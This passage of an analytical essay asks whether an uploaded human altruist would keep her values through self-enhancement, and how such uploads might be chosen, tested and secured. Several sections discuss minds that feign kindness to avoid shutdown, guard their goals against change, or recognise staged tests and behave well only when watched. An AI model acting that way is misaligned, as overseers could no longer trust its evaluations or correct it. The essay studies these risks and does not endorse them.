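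Even so, the week is good evidence that most of her memories and manner survived, and that her concern for people has not already collapsed. If she were a living woman, her friends could also infer a good deal from it about how she would behave over the following year. *Human Prosocial Preferences Are Related to Slow-Wave Activity in Sleep* notes earlier findings that a person's helpfulness tends to be stable over time and across situations. But those findings come from people with ordinary human brains, and her friends do not know whether the upload's brain changes in the same way.

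Invented numbers can illustrate how much the team learns when an upload passes a week of testing. Suppose the team thought beforehand that the upload had a 50 percent chance of being sound, a 20 percent chance of having an obvious fault and a 30 percent chance of having a slow one. A slow fault barely shows in a week, so an upload with one is as likely to pass as a sound upload.

| Condition of the upload | Chance before the interviews | Chance of passing if in this condition | Chance after she passes |
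|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 95% | 62% |
| Obvious fault | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Slow fault | 30% | 95% | 37% |

Passing the interviews makes it more likely that the upload will still be kind in a year, because it almost rules out an obvious fault. But the odds that the upload is sound rather than slowly failing were 5 to 3 before the interviews, and they are the same afterwards. Involving more friends or asking cleverer questions in the same week would hardly change those odds unless doing so could detect early drift.

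The friends also cannot be sure why the upload was kind to them. If she remembered how the original treated people, and knew that her operators might shut her down if she failed, she would have a reason to pretend. And if the friends came back after a year and found her colder, they could not be sure a copying fault was the cause, since a year of living as software might change even a perfect copy.

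## Whether an altruist would stay altruistic while enhancing themselves

Even a perfect copy of a kind woman would change once she began to edit her own mind. The usual argument that her kindness would last is that someone who cares about other people would not knowingly make herself stop caring. This argument comes from writing about AI, where it usually concerns machines with simple, explicit goals, and it is weaker for a human mind.

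### The argument that she would stay good

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. She cares about other people's good for its own sake.
2. She judges each proposed change to her mind by what she cares about now.
3. She can foresee what each change would do to her.
4. Therefore, she refuses any change that would make her care less.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, to illustrate why an altruist might stay altruistic. If someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill, he will probably refuse it, because he can see that people would die. He would be glad afterwards that he had taken it, but he has to decide with the values he has beforehand. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses an earlier version of the example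 to explain why Gandhi never used his free will to become evil. He could have done so, but nothing in his philosophy gave him a reason to.

A machine built to make paperclips would reason the same way. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that if such a machine considers making thumbtacks instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Its only standard is its present goal, and switching to thumbtacks would mean fewer paperclips.

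In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them. This applies only to final goals, so an altruist would stop supporting a charity that turned out to be useless. Bostrom thinks protecting final goals may matter even more to a software mind than survival, because an upload could accept her own deletion if a copy with the same goals carried on her work.

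If U measures how good an outcome is by her present values, she keeps those values when

E[U | she keeps her values] > E[U | she changes them],

where E[U | …] is the value she expects to follow from each choice.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined the argument mathematically and concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of each change and judges them by its current values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the further assumption that the agent's values do not themselves favour changing them. A human could fail to meet any of these conditions.

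### Altruism as a habit or as the default

In July 1999, den Otter told Yudkowsky on the Extropians list that a superintelligence would have no use for altruism. He argued that altruism, honour and bonding evolved in "tribal monkey-men" because they were weak and had to cooperate. He thought a mind that needed nobody's help would discard these habits as soon as it could, then remove any potential competitors. In March 2000, he called altruism a compromise between weak, mortal creatures who depend on one another.

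Yudkowsky replied that selfishness is also a product of evolution and just as arbitrary as honour. He called altruism "the default state of intelligence", because a selfish mind has to treat one individual as special and he knew of no rational reason to do so. In the 2000 exchange, he added that altruism and selfishness are separate adaptations, and that evolution favoured both because they helped genes to spread. He argued that if a superintelligence deleted its altruism as a relic, it could delete its urge to eliminate rivals on the same grounds. He also denied that an ability's origin settles its worth, since a pocket calculator that grew on a tree would still be useful if it gave the right answers.

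Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Den Otter assumed that a superintelligence would want total control but never explained why that desire would survive when its other desires did not. Still, a mind without selfishness would not necessarily care about other people, since it could be indifferent to everyone, including itself. Yudkowsky also used "altruism" in an unusual sense, to mean doing what is right and acting on the truth, and he expected love and bonding to disappear. He wrote in 2000 that if the universe turned out to have an objective purpose, that purpose would take precedence over his altruism. People who depended on such a mind would have to hope that its idea of what was right included their welfare.

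He was less confident than his slogan suggests. In the same 1999 message, he put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50 percent. He later gave up the idea that benevolence comes by default. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* still describes selfishness as an evolved trait, but says designers must build friendliness into a machine. By 2010, he and his co-authors described an enormous range of possible minds, from which designers would have to select one that prefers to be friendly.

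Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, counts against both of the 1999 positions. If it is right, becoming more intelligent does not by itself make a mind more selfish or more altruistic. A very intelligent altruist is possible, but the thesis does not settle whether a human mind could become one by editing itself.

Den Otter's argument does have force against kindness that was never a final value. People help others partly to win approval, get favours in return or avoid guilt. Bostrom warns against relying on a mind that behaves well only because it benefits from doing so, since its behaviour would change as soon as its situation did. For an upload, no longer needing anyone would be such a change. She might not know beforehand whether her kindness was a final value or a means to something else, because in ordinary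 life the two usually lead to the same actions.

### Kindness that depends on feelings

The human brain doesn't store a person's final values in one place. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues describe those values as extremely complicated and hard to see by introspection. Losing sleep can affect how helpful people are, and Parkinson's drugs can affect their impulses, which suggests that what a person wants depends partly on processes that seem to have little to do with values.

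An altruist may be motivated by feelings that an upgrade could unintentionally weaken. Suppose she has always been patient with people because she enjoys their company and finds them surprising. After several upgrades, she might be able to predict most conversations before they began. She would still believe that people matter, but she would no longer feel the pleasure that used to move her to act on that belief.

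An altruist could become far more intelligent than other people and still care about them. Adults care about newborn babies, who understand far less than they do. But people evolved a strong response to babies, and nobody knows whether a greatly enhanced mind would keep that response or extend it to ordinary adults.

Some people not only want others to do well but also want to be compassionate themselves. Bostrom includes this second kind of wish among the final goals an agent might have. An upload with this wish would have a reason to restore her compassion if it faded, which protects her altruism better than compassion alone would. She would still have to notice the loss, and the wish itself would have to survive the upgrades.

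### Judging changes by present values

People do not always compare the futures their choices lead to. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that "model-free" learning machines never do. They repeat whatever has brought reward before without predicting what will follow. Humans seem to do some of both. For example, someone may have another drink while planning to stop. An upload who could change her mood in a moment would constantly be tempted to repeat what had felt good without considering the consequences.

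Even a careful altruist has other values. She may love her family, enjoy her work and want some peace. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its whole set of goals. Similarly, keeping her concern for strangers helps them, but she may lose sleep, time with her children and peace of mind. If she gave all of these equal weight, she might decide, by her present values, to care a little less about strangers.

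People also change their final values knowingly. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, though she may not particularly like children now. He suggests she may want to become someone who loves a child, or may want the life of a parent and accept the change in her values that comes with it. He adds that an agent might alter its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or to free up storage taken by values it will hardly ever use.

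*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, makes a more radical objection. It argues that an agent does not act irrationally by abandoning a goal. The agent can take every step the goal requires for as long as it has the goal, and it no longer needs to take those steps once it drops the goal, so it never has a goal that it fails to pursue.

One reply is that deciding to drop a goal is itself an action, and the agent takes it while it still has the goal. A mind that chooses actions by their effect on the goal would therefore not drop it. This seems right for a machine that always chooses this way, but people often don't. The objection is also weaker when the agent is moral. In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author accepts that someone who believes an outcome is wrong might have a reason not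 to become a person who would bring it about. An altruist who thinks cruelty is wrong has that reason, as well as her wish to prevent cruelty.

### Foreseeing a smarter self

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues say the Gandhi example applies only if the mind correctly predicts the results of modifying itself. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an upload considering a change that doubles her working memory would not know everything her smarter self would go on to think. If she could work all of it out in advance, she would already be as capable as the upgrade was supposed to make her.

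An upload might be able to check that an upgraded mind was still trying to help people without predicting how it would do so. The same paper points out that nobody can prove by inspection that the chess computer Deep Blue will beat Garry Kasparov, but its programmers might be able to show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Engineers would need to find something similar in a brain, and no one knows how to do that, even with a complete record of every neuron.

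The parts of the brain also depend on one another. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) describes the human brain as being at a "local optimum", meaning that small changes would usually make it worse. But it is an optimum only for leaving descendants in ancient conditions where food was scarce. Some changes that would have left people with fewer descendants then might therefore make an upload more intelligent. Evolution gives us no evidence, however, about whether people would stay kind after such changes.

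Williams syndrome shows that a single change can affect both intellect and social motives. People with the syndrome lack a small section of chromosome 7. As children they are unusually sociable and have little fear of strangers. They often speak fluently but struggle with arithmetic. An engineer who altered a brain to improve one ability could also disturb its social motives, and might make the person less sociable.

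In 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that human minds are "NOT designed to tolerate architectural changes". He thought the risk of destructive insanity was so high that he would trust a designed AI over an upload, and even over himself. In 2000 he told den Otter that growing self-awareness alone could leave a personality in shreds. He said a person could build new motives to replace the old ones if the changes came gradually, but might go mad if several came at once.

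He based this prediction largely on studying his own mind, and nobody has tested it. Brains adapt, and people often recover some abilities after an injury, but recovering an ability is different from recovering the same balance of motives. His comparison also assumed an AI with a clean design that its makers understood. Developers now train AI systems instead of writing out the systems' goals, so present AI lacks that advantage. The 2010 paper was more favourable to emulation, and listed emulating people with known motivations as one possible route to safe AI.

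Trying each change on a copy first, the method Sotala describes, would catch obvious damage but could miss a gradual loss of concern.

### Losses an altruist might accept

Someone who meets all three conditions might still choose to become less altruistic, because she currently wants the best results for other people and could sometimes achieve them by caring less.

A doctor might be so distressed by her patients' pain that she can work only a few hours a day. As an upload, she could dull the distress and treat many more people. If, to use invented numbers, an upgrade doubled what she could achieve with a given effort but reduced the effort she makes for others by 10 percent, she would do 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times as much good, so an altruist might well accept. After seven such upgrades, her willingness to make an effort for others would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent of what it was. She would still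 be doing far more good than before, but she might now act on a rival desire that she had once overruled. She would also be deciding on each later upgrade with less concern for others than she had when she accepted the first.

Threats could also lead an altruist to change its values. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a mind that can read a paperclip-making machine's source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it rewrites its goal. Gandhi might likewise take a pill that made him indifferent to others if a thousand people would die should he refuse. An upload whose values other people could read and verify would be especially vulnerable to such threats.

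### Value drift and honest changes of mind

Values can change for the better, so an altruist who refused every change would keep her moral mistakes as well as her kindness. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues observe that an AI holding to the explicit morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they also expect most random changes to make values worse.

Value drift is a change in what a mind ultimately cares about that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Whether the earlier self would endorse a change depends largely on what it knows when asked. A slave owner in 1800 would probably have rejected abolition on a first hearing, but he might have accepted it after learning more about the lives of enslaved people and thinking carefully about the arguments. A fair test would therefore give the earlier self the relevant facts, the strongest objections and time to think.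 The 2010 paper similarly suggests an AI that would do what people would ask of it if they knew more, thought faster and could consider more moral arguments.

Two uploads might both start spending less on helping people, one because she has honestly changed her mind and the other because her values have drifted. The first has studied how animals live and concluded that she had ignored a great deal of suffering. When she explains this to a saved copy of her earlier self, the copy agrees after a month's thought. The second has edited out her distress at human pain and now finds people's troubles trivial. When she explains this to her own saved copy, the copy is horrified.

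This test becomes harder to use as the upload becomes more intelligent. Her reasons may depend on ideas that no unenhanced person can follow, and she may be able to persuade her earlier self of things that are false. A change that passes the test could also be bad for everyone else. For example, she might sincerely conclude, after philosophical reflection, that human lives matter less than she had thought.

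Drift is also difficult to reverse, because a mind's reason for preserving its values applies to whatever values it has now. If Gandhi took the pill by mistake, he would refuse the antidote for the same reason he would have refused the pill. Each later version of an upload might carefully guard her current values and have no wish to return to the original ones.

### The odds over a hundred upgrades

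Small risks add up when mistakes last. As an illustration, suppose an upload makes 100 upgrades, each with an independent 1 percent chance of spoiling her altruism for good. The chance that it survives them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a checker catches and reverses nine out of ten harmful changes, the risk per upgrade falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance of survival becomes

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The second figure assumes that the checker stays equally good throughout. If the upload checks herself, every upgrade also changes the checker.

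| Who checks the upgrades | Share of harmful changes caught | Chance that her altruism survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0.37 |
| Someone whose judgement never changes | 90% throughout | 0.90 |
| The upload, whose checking improves | Rises steadily from 90% to 99% | 0.95 |
| The upload, whose checking gets worse | Falls steadily from 90% to zero | 0.58 |

Greater intelligence might well make an altruist better at finding her own damaged memories or faulty reasoning. It is less clear that it would help her find damaged values, because she would need to judge them by a standard that the damage had not touched. If an upgrade made other people's pain seem less important, she might think it had cured her of being oversensitive.

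She might also lose the ability to notice a fault. In the 2000 exchange, Yudkowsky mentioned anosognosia, a condition that can follow damage to the right side of the brain. A patient may not know that her left arm is paralysed. She invents reasons for not moving it and becomes angry when anyone contradicts her. An upload who was similarly unaware of changes in her own motives would sincerely report that nothing had changed.

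The 1 percent figure is invented, and real upgrades would not be independent. If they all relied on one theory of how the brain produces kindness, they would tend to succeed or fail together. Altruism would then be more likely to survive than the simple calculation suggests, but a checker who relied on the same theory could miss every fault. A longer series of upgrades would need a much lower risk at each step. Yudkowsky and his colleagues imagine an AI making a million changes to its own code. For a 90 percent chance that none did lasting harm, the risk per change would have to be about one in ten million.

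Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show mathematically how small errors of choice can build up. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step. It discounts the future, so that value one step away counts for only a fraction γ of value now. It also sometimes makes a choice that is worse than the best one by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most it can have lost is, up to a constant factor,

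min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)),

where 1/(1−γ) is all the value it could have had. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the total available is 100. The possible loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500, but after about 920 steps it is the whole 100. The loss grows because the agent discounts distant harm. A change that will do great damage much later can look like a negligible slip when the agent makes it.

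An agent that always chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong idea of what is valuable does not deteriorate in this way. With the same numbers, its worst loss stays at about 2ε/(1−γ) = 2. An upload would probably make both kinds of error. The growing losses are a worst case for an agent that can change itself without limit and that no one else can correct. In this model, an altruist who gave nearly as much weight to the distant future as to the present would deteriorate more slowly.

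### Taking small steps

One remedy is to make each change small. Yudkowsky told den Otter that a slow transition, with events in the right order, would have a fairly high chance of producing someone like himself, but he could not say what would happen after that.

Dividing an enhancement into small steps leaves the total risk about the same if the risk of each step is proportional to its size. One large upgrade with a 10 percent chance of spoiling the upload's altruism leaves a 90 percent chance that it survives. Ten upgrades with a 1 percent risk each leave 0.99¹⁰, which is also about 90 percent. If the risk were proportional to the square of the size, each small upgrade would have a 0.1 percent risk, and the chance of survival would rise to about 99 percent. Nobody knows how the risk would scale in a brain. A more dependable benefit of small steps is that someone can inspect the upload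 after each one and undo that step.

A series of acceptable steps can end somewhere unacceptable. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a person who has no wish for permanent bliss but edits her brain on a bad day to feel slightly better. After the edit, permanent bliss seems less unappealing, so she makes another small edit, and then another. A rule that allowed each version to be up to 1 percent less caring than the last would allow a loss of 63 percent over 100 upgrades. Each version should therefore be compared with the original person rather than with the previous version.

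Checking the effects of each change also takes time. If each of 100 upgrades took a year of the upload's experience to test, she would need 100 years of experience, or 20 calendar years at five times human speed. Less cautious projects could overtake her in that time.

### Asking earlier versions to judge

An upload could save a copy of herself before her first upgrade and run it whenever she wanted a later version judged. The copy would start from the same saved state each time, so it would keep her original values without drifting. It could also compare the latest version directly with her original self, which no living person can do for herself.

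If the original is the judge, it would fall further behind with every upgrade. By the hundredth, it might understand very little of how the upgraded mind thinks. It could still ask about simple cases, such as whether the upgraded mind would let a stranger die to save itself some trouble, but a mind that wanted to pass would know the right answers. A more recent version would be harder to fool, but its own values might already have drifted from the original's.

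Having several earlier versions judge the upgraded upload together would help somewhat. The original could reject anything plainly cruel, while recent versions looked for subtler faults. But they would all share the original's blind spots, and an original who shared the prejudices of her time might veto real moral progress. Someone would also have to tell a newly started copy what had happened since it was saved, and if the upgraded upload did this, she could leave things out. The verdict would have no effect unless someone could force her to accept it.

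### Improving self-knowledge before intelligence

Another remedy is to reorder the upgrades so that the upload learns to observe her own motives before she becomes much more intelligent. She could then see which feelings her kindness depends on and avoid disturbing them. She might also notice excuses and self-deception that would otherwise distort her judgement of later changes.

But better self-knowledge is itself an upgrade, and it could damage the motives it reveals. A woman who discovered that much of her generosity came from guilt, or from wanting to be liked, might remove those motives before she had anything to replace them.

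Being able to change emotions as well as observe them would add another risk. Yudkowsky thought that uploads would probably gain full control of their emotions before they began to raise their intelligence. This did not reassure him, because he felt able to predict how rising intelligence affects human emotions, at least up to his own level, but not what would happen when the upload could choose those effects. He had also found that the more he practised altering himself, the less anxious he became about altering other things. An upload might therefore lose her fear of making mistakes early on, even though that fear helped to keep her careful.

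Engineers could let an uploaded altruist observe her emotions but not edit them. This would prevent the quickest kinds of damage. But people already change their own feelings by choosing what to pay attention to and whom to spend time with. An upload who understood exactly how her compassion worked could wear it down in the same way.

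## Choosing, testing and guarding the person to be uploaded

Any enhancement would build on the first upload's existing character, so a project would need good reasons for choosing one person over another. Yudkowsky refused in a 1999 message to trust any mind whose source code he could not read, but he also predicted whom people would choose if they did upload humans. He thought the "HUGE ORGANIZATION" that could first do it would be far more likely to choose Lee Daniel Crocker, whom he called altruistic and respectful of other people's goals, than the openly selfish den Otter. If den Otter somehow raised the money to do it alone, Yudkowsky expected someone to get scared and destroy his laboratories.

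Yudkowsky concluded that altruism is the best strategy "even from a selfish perspective". If he was right, a selfish person who wanted to be uploaded would have good reason to spend years acting like an altruist. His prediction also assumes an organisation that wants the best for everybody, whereas a government or company might prefer someone loyal to itself.

### Whether any human is good enough

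Some critics think it would be a terrible mistake to give superhuman power to any human upload, however good. They argue that having human desires is different from caring about other people's. Stalin had human desires, and that did not protect the people he ruled. Societies need locks and police because ordinary people, most of whom have a conscience, still put themselves first often enough to harm others. Even devoted parents keep some interests of their own. A mind that was safe with unchecked power would want nothing for itself, and would value its own survival only as a way to keep helping others.

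Courts and police can restrain an ordinary person because together they are much stronger, but they might not be stronger than an upload who thinks faster than they do and can copy herself. The critics also worry about uploading moral people, since someone certain of what is good for others might start to manage their lives. They conclude that enhanced uploads would be safe only if supervised by an even more capable AI that people had already made trustworthy.

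The critics are right that ordinary decency is not enough, but a project that already had a trustworthy AI would have little need to upload anyone first. The choice becomes pressing only if no such AI exists, and then the alternative to a human may be an artificial mind whose goals nobody knows. Most people have a sense of fairness and some sympathy for others, which a machine built to make paperclips lacks. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon described general AI as volatile and suggested that emulation might help people build a safe version, though she did not regard emulation as a stable place to stop.

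A decent human looks like a better choice than an indifferent machine. Even if she became a tyrant, she would probably want some people to live and be happy. But humans have motives an indifferent machine would lack, such as revenge, so the worst human ruler could be crueller than the worst machine. Good people also disagree about what is good. One altruist might want the greatest total happiness and another the highest average, and with enough power they would create very different worlds.

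### Experiments on whether power changes people

Many rulers have abused power, but most of them had fought to get it. Perhaps power corrupted them, or perhaps corrupt people are more likely to seek it. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues) separated the two explanations by giving power to people at random.

Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader decided how to divide real money with anonymous followers in the same room. In the version with one follower, the leader received 220 points and the follower 190 unless the leader chose otherwise. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to gain 150 points while their followers lost 180. Some had three followers instead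 of one, with the same total loss spread among them.

The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would choose one of the options that took money from followers.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked participants what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3 percent named the selfish option. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. Of these, 72 chosen at random gained two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47 percent of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. The estimated chance that a leader would be selfish in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20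 to 39 percent among those who gained power and stayed at about 14 percent among the rest.

Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, describes later research linking higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. An upload's makers would have to decide how to model her hormones, but Bendahan and colleagues measured only natural levels, so their results do not show that a lower testosterone setting would make her safer.

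These experiments also changed other things when they gave leaders more power. With three followers, each lost 20 points under the selfish option instead of 60, which may have made that option seem less harsh. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish. The results may therefore partly reflect a larger temptation and a smaller harm to each victim. An upload could face both, since she might be able to take a little from each of a billion people.

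Other researchers have found that character does make a difference. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. It measured moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's view of themselves. When they felt powerful, people with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly, while those with a weak one acted more selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make the first group more aware of moral questions and the second group less aware. This does not directly contradict the Swiss result, which concerned honesty scores and control over other people's money rather than moral identity and feelings of power.

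Reviews that combine many studies also have mixed results. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), which covers 813 samples and about 270,000 people, found that power is associated with more attention to rewards, better moods and less inhibited behaviour. A less inhibited person might act more readily on kind impulses as well as selfish ones. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found more unethical behaviour among people with power, but less among people with status. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others.

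That average combines public and private behaviour, which differed greatly. When other people could see what they did, participants who felt powerful helped more than those who did not, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, they helped less, by 0.37, although this second result could be due to chance. They also helped more when an appeal stressed the benefit to themselves, but not when it stressed the benefit to others. The exact figures are uncertain because only 10 of the 106 results came from clearly public settings and some entries in the published data have inconsistent signs. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) points the same way. In its experiment with 140 people, whether a film meant to arouse a desire for power made them more generous depended on whether an experimenter was present when they gave.

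Researchers often try to make people feel powerful by having them recall a time when they had power or by showing them words related to it, but these standard methods have not held up well. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports that they did not change participants' sense of power in the first two of three preregistered studies. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* found that power made people slightly more willing to take risks in hypothetical choices but not in choices with real consequences, which may be because participants guessed what the researchers expected. Neither paper repeats the experiments of Bendahan or DeCelles. The Swiss design is less open to this criticism because the leaders' decisions affected real payments, and its second experiment supported the main result of the first.

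Even a reliable laboratory result would be weak evidence about how an upload would behave. The Swiss leaders were students of about 21 who controlled small sums for a short time. They could not change the rules, stop anyone from removing them, or copy themselves. Taking a few extra francs from a stranger in a game also might not predict serious harm, since someone who would never take the money might do terrible things for a cause. The experiments measured greed, but a powerful altruist may be more likely to go wrong by overruling people for what she believes is their own good.

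### Judging a candidate from her life

In the experiments, more than half of the Swiss leaders with little power broke the standard they had set for a responsible leader. This suggests that a selection panel should give more weight to what a candidate did with power than to what she says about it. Public generosity is also weak evidence if powerful people behave better when others are watching. Her former employees, students or tenants may know more than her colleagues about how she privately treats people who depend on her.

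Few people have held great power and given it up willingly, so the panel would have few candidates if it required this. A wider search would include people whose kindness nobody has tested in this way. Some volunteers would apply because they wanted the power. The panel could instead approach people who had not applied, but it would have to avoid pressuring a conscientious person into agreeing to die in the scan.

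### Putting copies through staged temptations

Uploading would allow tests that nobody can give a living person. Engineers could save an uploaded person's state, tempt one copy, and then start another from the same state with no memory of the test. They could repeat this many times, changing one detail each time. For example, one copy might discover a way to send public money to her family while believing that the system recorded everything. A second copy would find the same opportunity but believe that the recording had failed. By comparing many such pairs, the testers would learn how much her honesty depended on believing she was watched.

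*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses tests like these on Emma, a generic emulation built from thousands of people's scans. The company tricks Emma into believing that she has escaped, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her goals or kill her enemies. It exposes her to betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values change. Later, it puts groups of copies together and lets them believe they could overthrow humanity. When Emma chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again.

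A team that had chosen someone for her character should not adjust her in this way. If engineers changed an upload every time she failed a test, they would eventually produce somebody who passed, but her earlier life would then be much weaker evidence about how she would behave. Emma also experiences about 10 million years during one stage of her testing, which takes just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, each copy of a real upload would experience only about 10 years in that time.

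The number of tests limits what the team can conclude. Suppose a copy has a chance p of giving in to each temptation, and 300 copies in 300 different situations all resist. If p were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The team could therefore be fairly confident that p was below 1 percent in situations like those it had tested. But an upload who held power for years might face thousands of temptations, and even a 1 percent chance of failure each time would make an eventual failure very likely. If each test took a week of machine time, 300 tests would also cost about $1 billion to $4 billion at the LessWrong memo's estimated rates for running an emulation.

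The copies may suspect that they are being tested, because a candidate who agreed to testing before her scan would have reason to distrust any unusually tempting opportunity. Bradley and Saad compare such an emulation to a prisoner who behaves well to be released, without sharing the prison's aims. If the copies recognised 90 percent of the tests and behaved well in all of those, only 30 of the 300 results would be informative, and the team could rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. The team would not know how many tests the copies had recognised unless it could read their suspicions from the state of their neurons.

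The copies would also have a strong motive to misrepresent themselves. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links lower power to more lying for self-promotion, and a copy whose survival depends on her testers has almost no power. The team could keep the final upload unsure whether the tests had ended, which might restrain a selfish person. But a good person might then hesitate in a real emergency because she thought it was a test.

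### Harm to the copies and the limits of consent

If the copies are conscious, these tests could seriously harm them. A copy who believes that her brother has died will grieve even though he is alive. Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment would wrong Emma in at least ten ways, including by deceiving her, confining her, making her suffer and destroying copies of her. They reject the defence that the company is protecting humanity from a dangerous mind, because the company created the danger. They also doubt that a pleasant life afterwards would make up for the harm. It could not compensate a copy the company had already deleted, since benefiting one person does not repair a wrong done to another.

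Anders Sandberg raised similar concerns in a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his view that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a living mouse's tail. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of the paper, lists other questions he considered, including when it is acceptable to "kill" or "revive" an emulation and what happens if someone kills one version while others keep running.

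Unlike Emma, an upload of a particular person could have agreed to the tests in advance, but her agreement probably would not bind the copies. If each copy is a new person, the original had no right to consent for it. If each copy is still the original, she should be able to change her mind, as volunteers in a medical trial can. But if a copy refused, the team could restore an earlier copy who had not yet refused. The team also could not ask a copy to agree to a particular deception without spoiling the test. Asking her afterwards would be little better if engineers had since altered her attitudes, and Bradley and Saad object to consent obtained that way.

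The team could reduce some of these harms by using the mildest tests that would reveal what it needed to know, stopping whenever a copy asked to leave, and storing the copies afterwards instead of deleting them. The synapses of one human emulation would take up about 2.7 petabytes. Disks to hold that much data would cost about $30,000 at 2023 prices, less than it would cost to run the emulation for two hours. A stored copy would still have lost the life she was living, but someone could restart her later.

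The team would also need to decide in advance what to do if the upload failed its tests. If the scan is destructive, the tests can begin only after the candidate's brain is gone, so the team could not reject her and return her to her old life. She would have given up her body for the project, and treating her decently might mean paying to run her for many years without giving her the power she was meant to hold.

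### Who controls the computer

Whoever owns the computer could stop the upload, alter her mind or feed her false information about the world. An article on Gizmodo adds that people could copy emulations illegally and might dispute who owns a brain scan. It also raises the question of whether an emulation should have a right to run in real time, since an owner who slowed her down could cut her off from other people. Trusting an upload therefore also means trusting the owner, the staff who run the machine and anyone who can break into it.

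A thief with a copy of the upload could question her repeatedly, restoring the same saved state after every refusal until some argument, lie or threat worked. An altruist might be especially easy to coerce this way, because the thief could convince her that helping would save lives, either by threatening other people or by inventing an emergency that only she could solve.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors. If computing time is easy to steal, emulations or their allies could take over other people's machines and run more copies, which could upset the balance of power between countries.

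They also conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The limits of present hardware support this conclusion. A thief would need about 20,000 advanced chips to run one stolen upload, and few organisations could assemble that many unnoticed. Copying the upload's 2.7 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 25 days. Faster computers and networks would weaken both protections.

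Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing the methods would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers, but might make it more dangerous if they could not. They tentatively favour open research and free software because some arguments suggest that good security is possible. Even if they are right, a project could publish its emulation software and still keep the scan of a particular person secret, which it would have strong reasons to do.

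The project could encrypt the stored scan and divide the key among five institutions, so that starting a copy would require at least three of them. If each institution had an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be about 0.9 percent. The divided key would protect the stored scan, but the operators of a running upload would still have access to her whole mind.

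Cryptographers are developing a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which could in principle let a machine run a program that its operators could not understand or usefully alter. With current methods, this might slow the program by a factor of about 10 billion. An upload who would otherwise run at five times human speed would then take about 60 years to experience one second. Much faster methods may be developed, but an operator could still restore the upload to an earlier state and try different inputs. Preventing that would require trusted hardware that allowed the upload only one continuous history. The operator could still delete her.

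These protections would also hinder oversight. A lock that stopped a thief from rewinding the upload would stop the project's own testers too, and they couldn't check her mind for signs of drift after an upgrade if nobody could read it. The project could finish its tests before locking her mind, but it would then have to rely on those results for as long as the lock held.

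## Sharing power among several uploads

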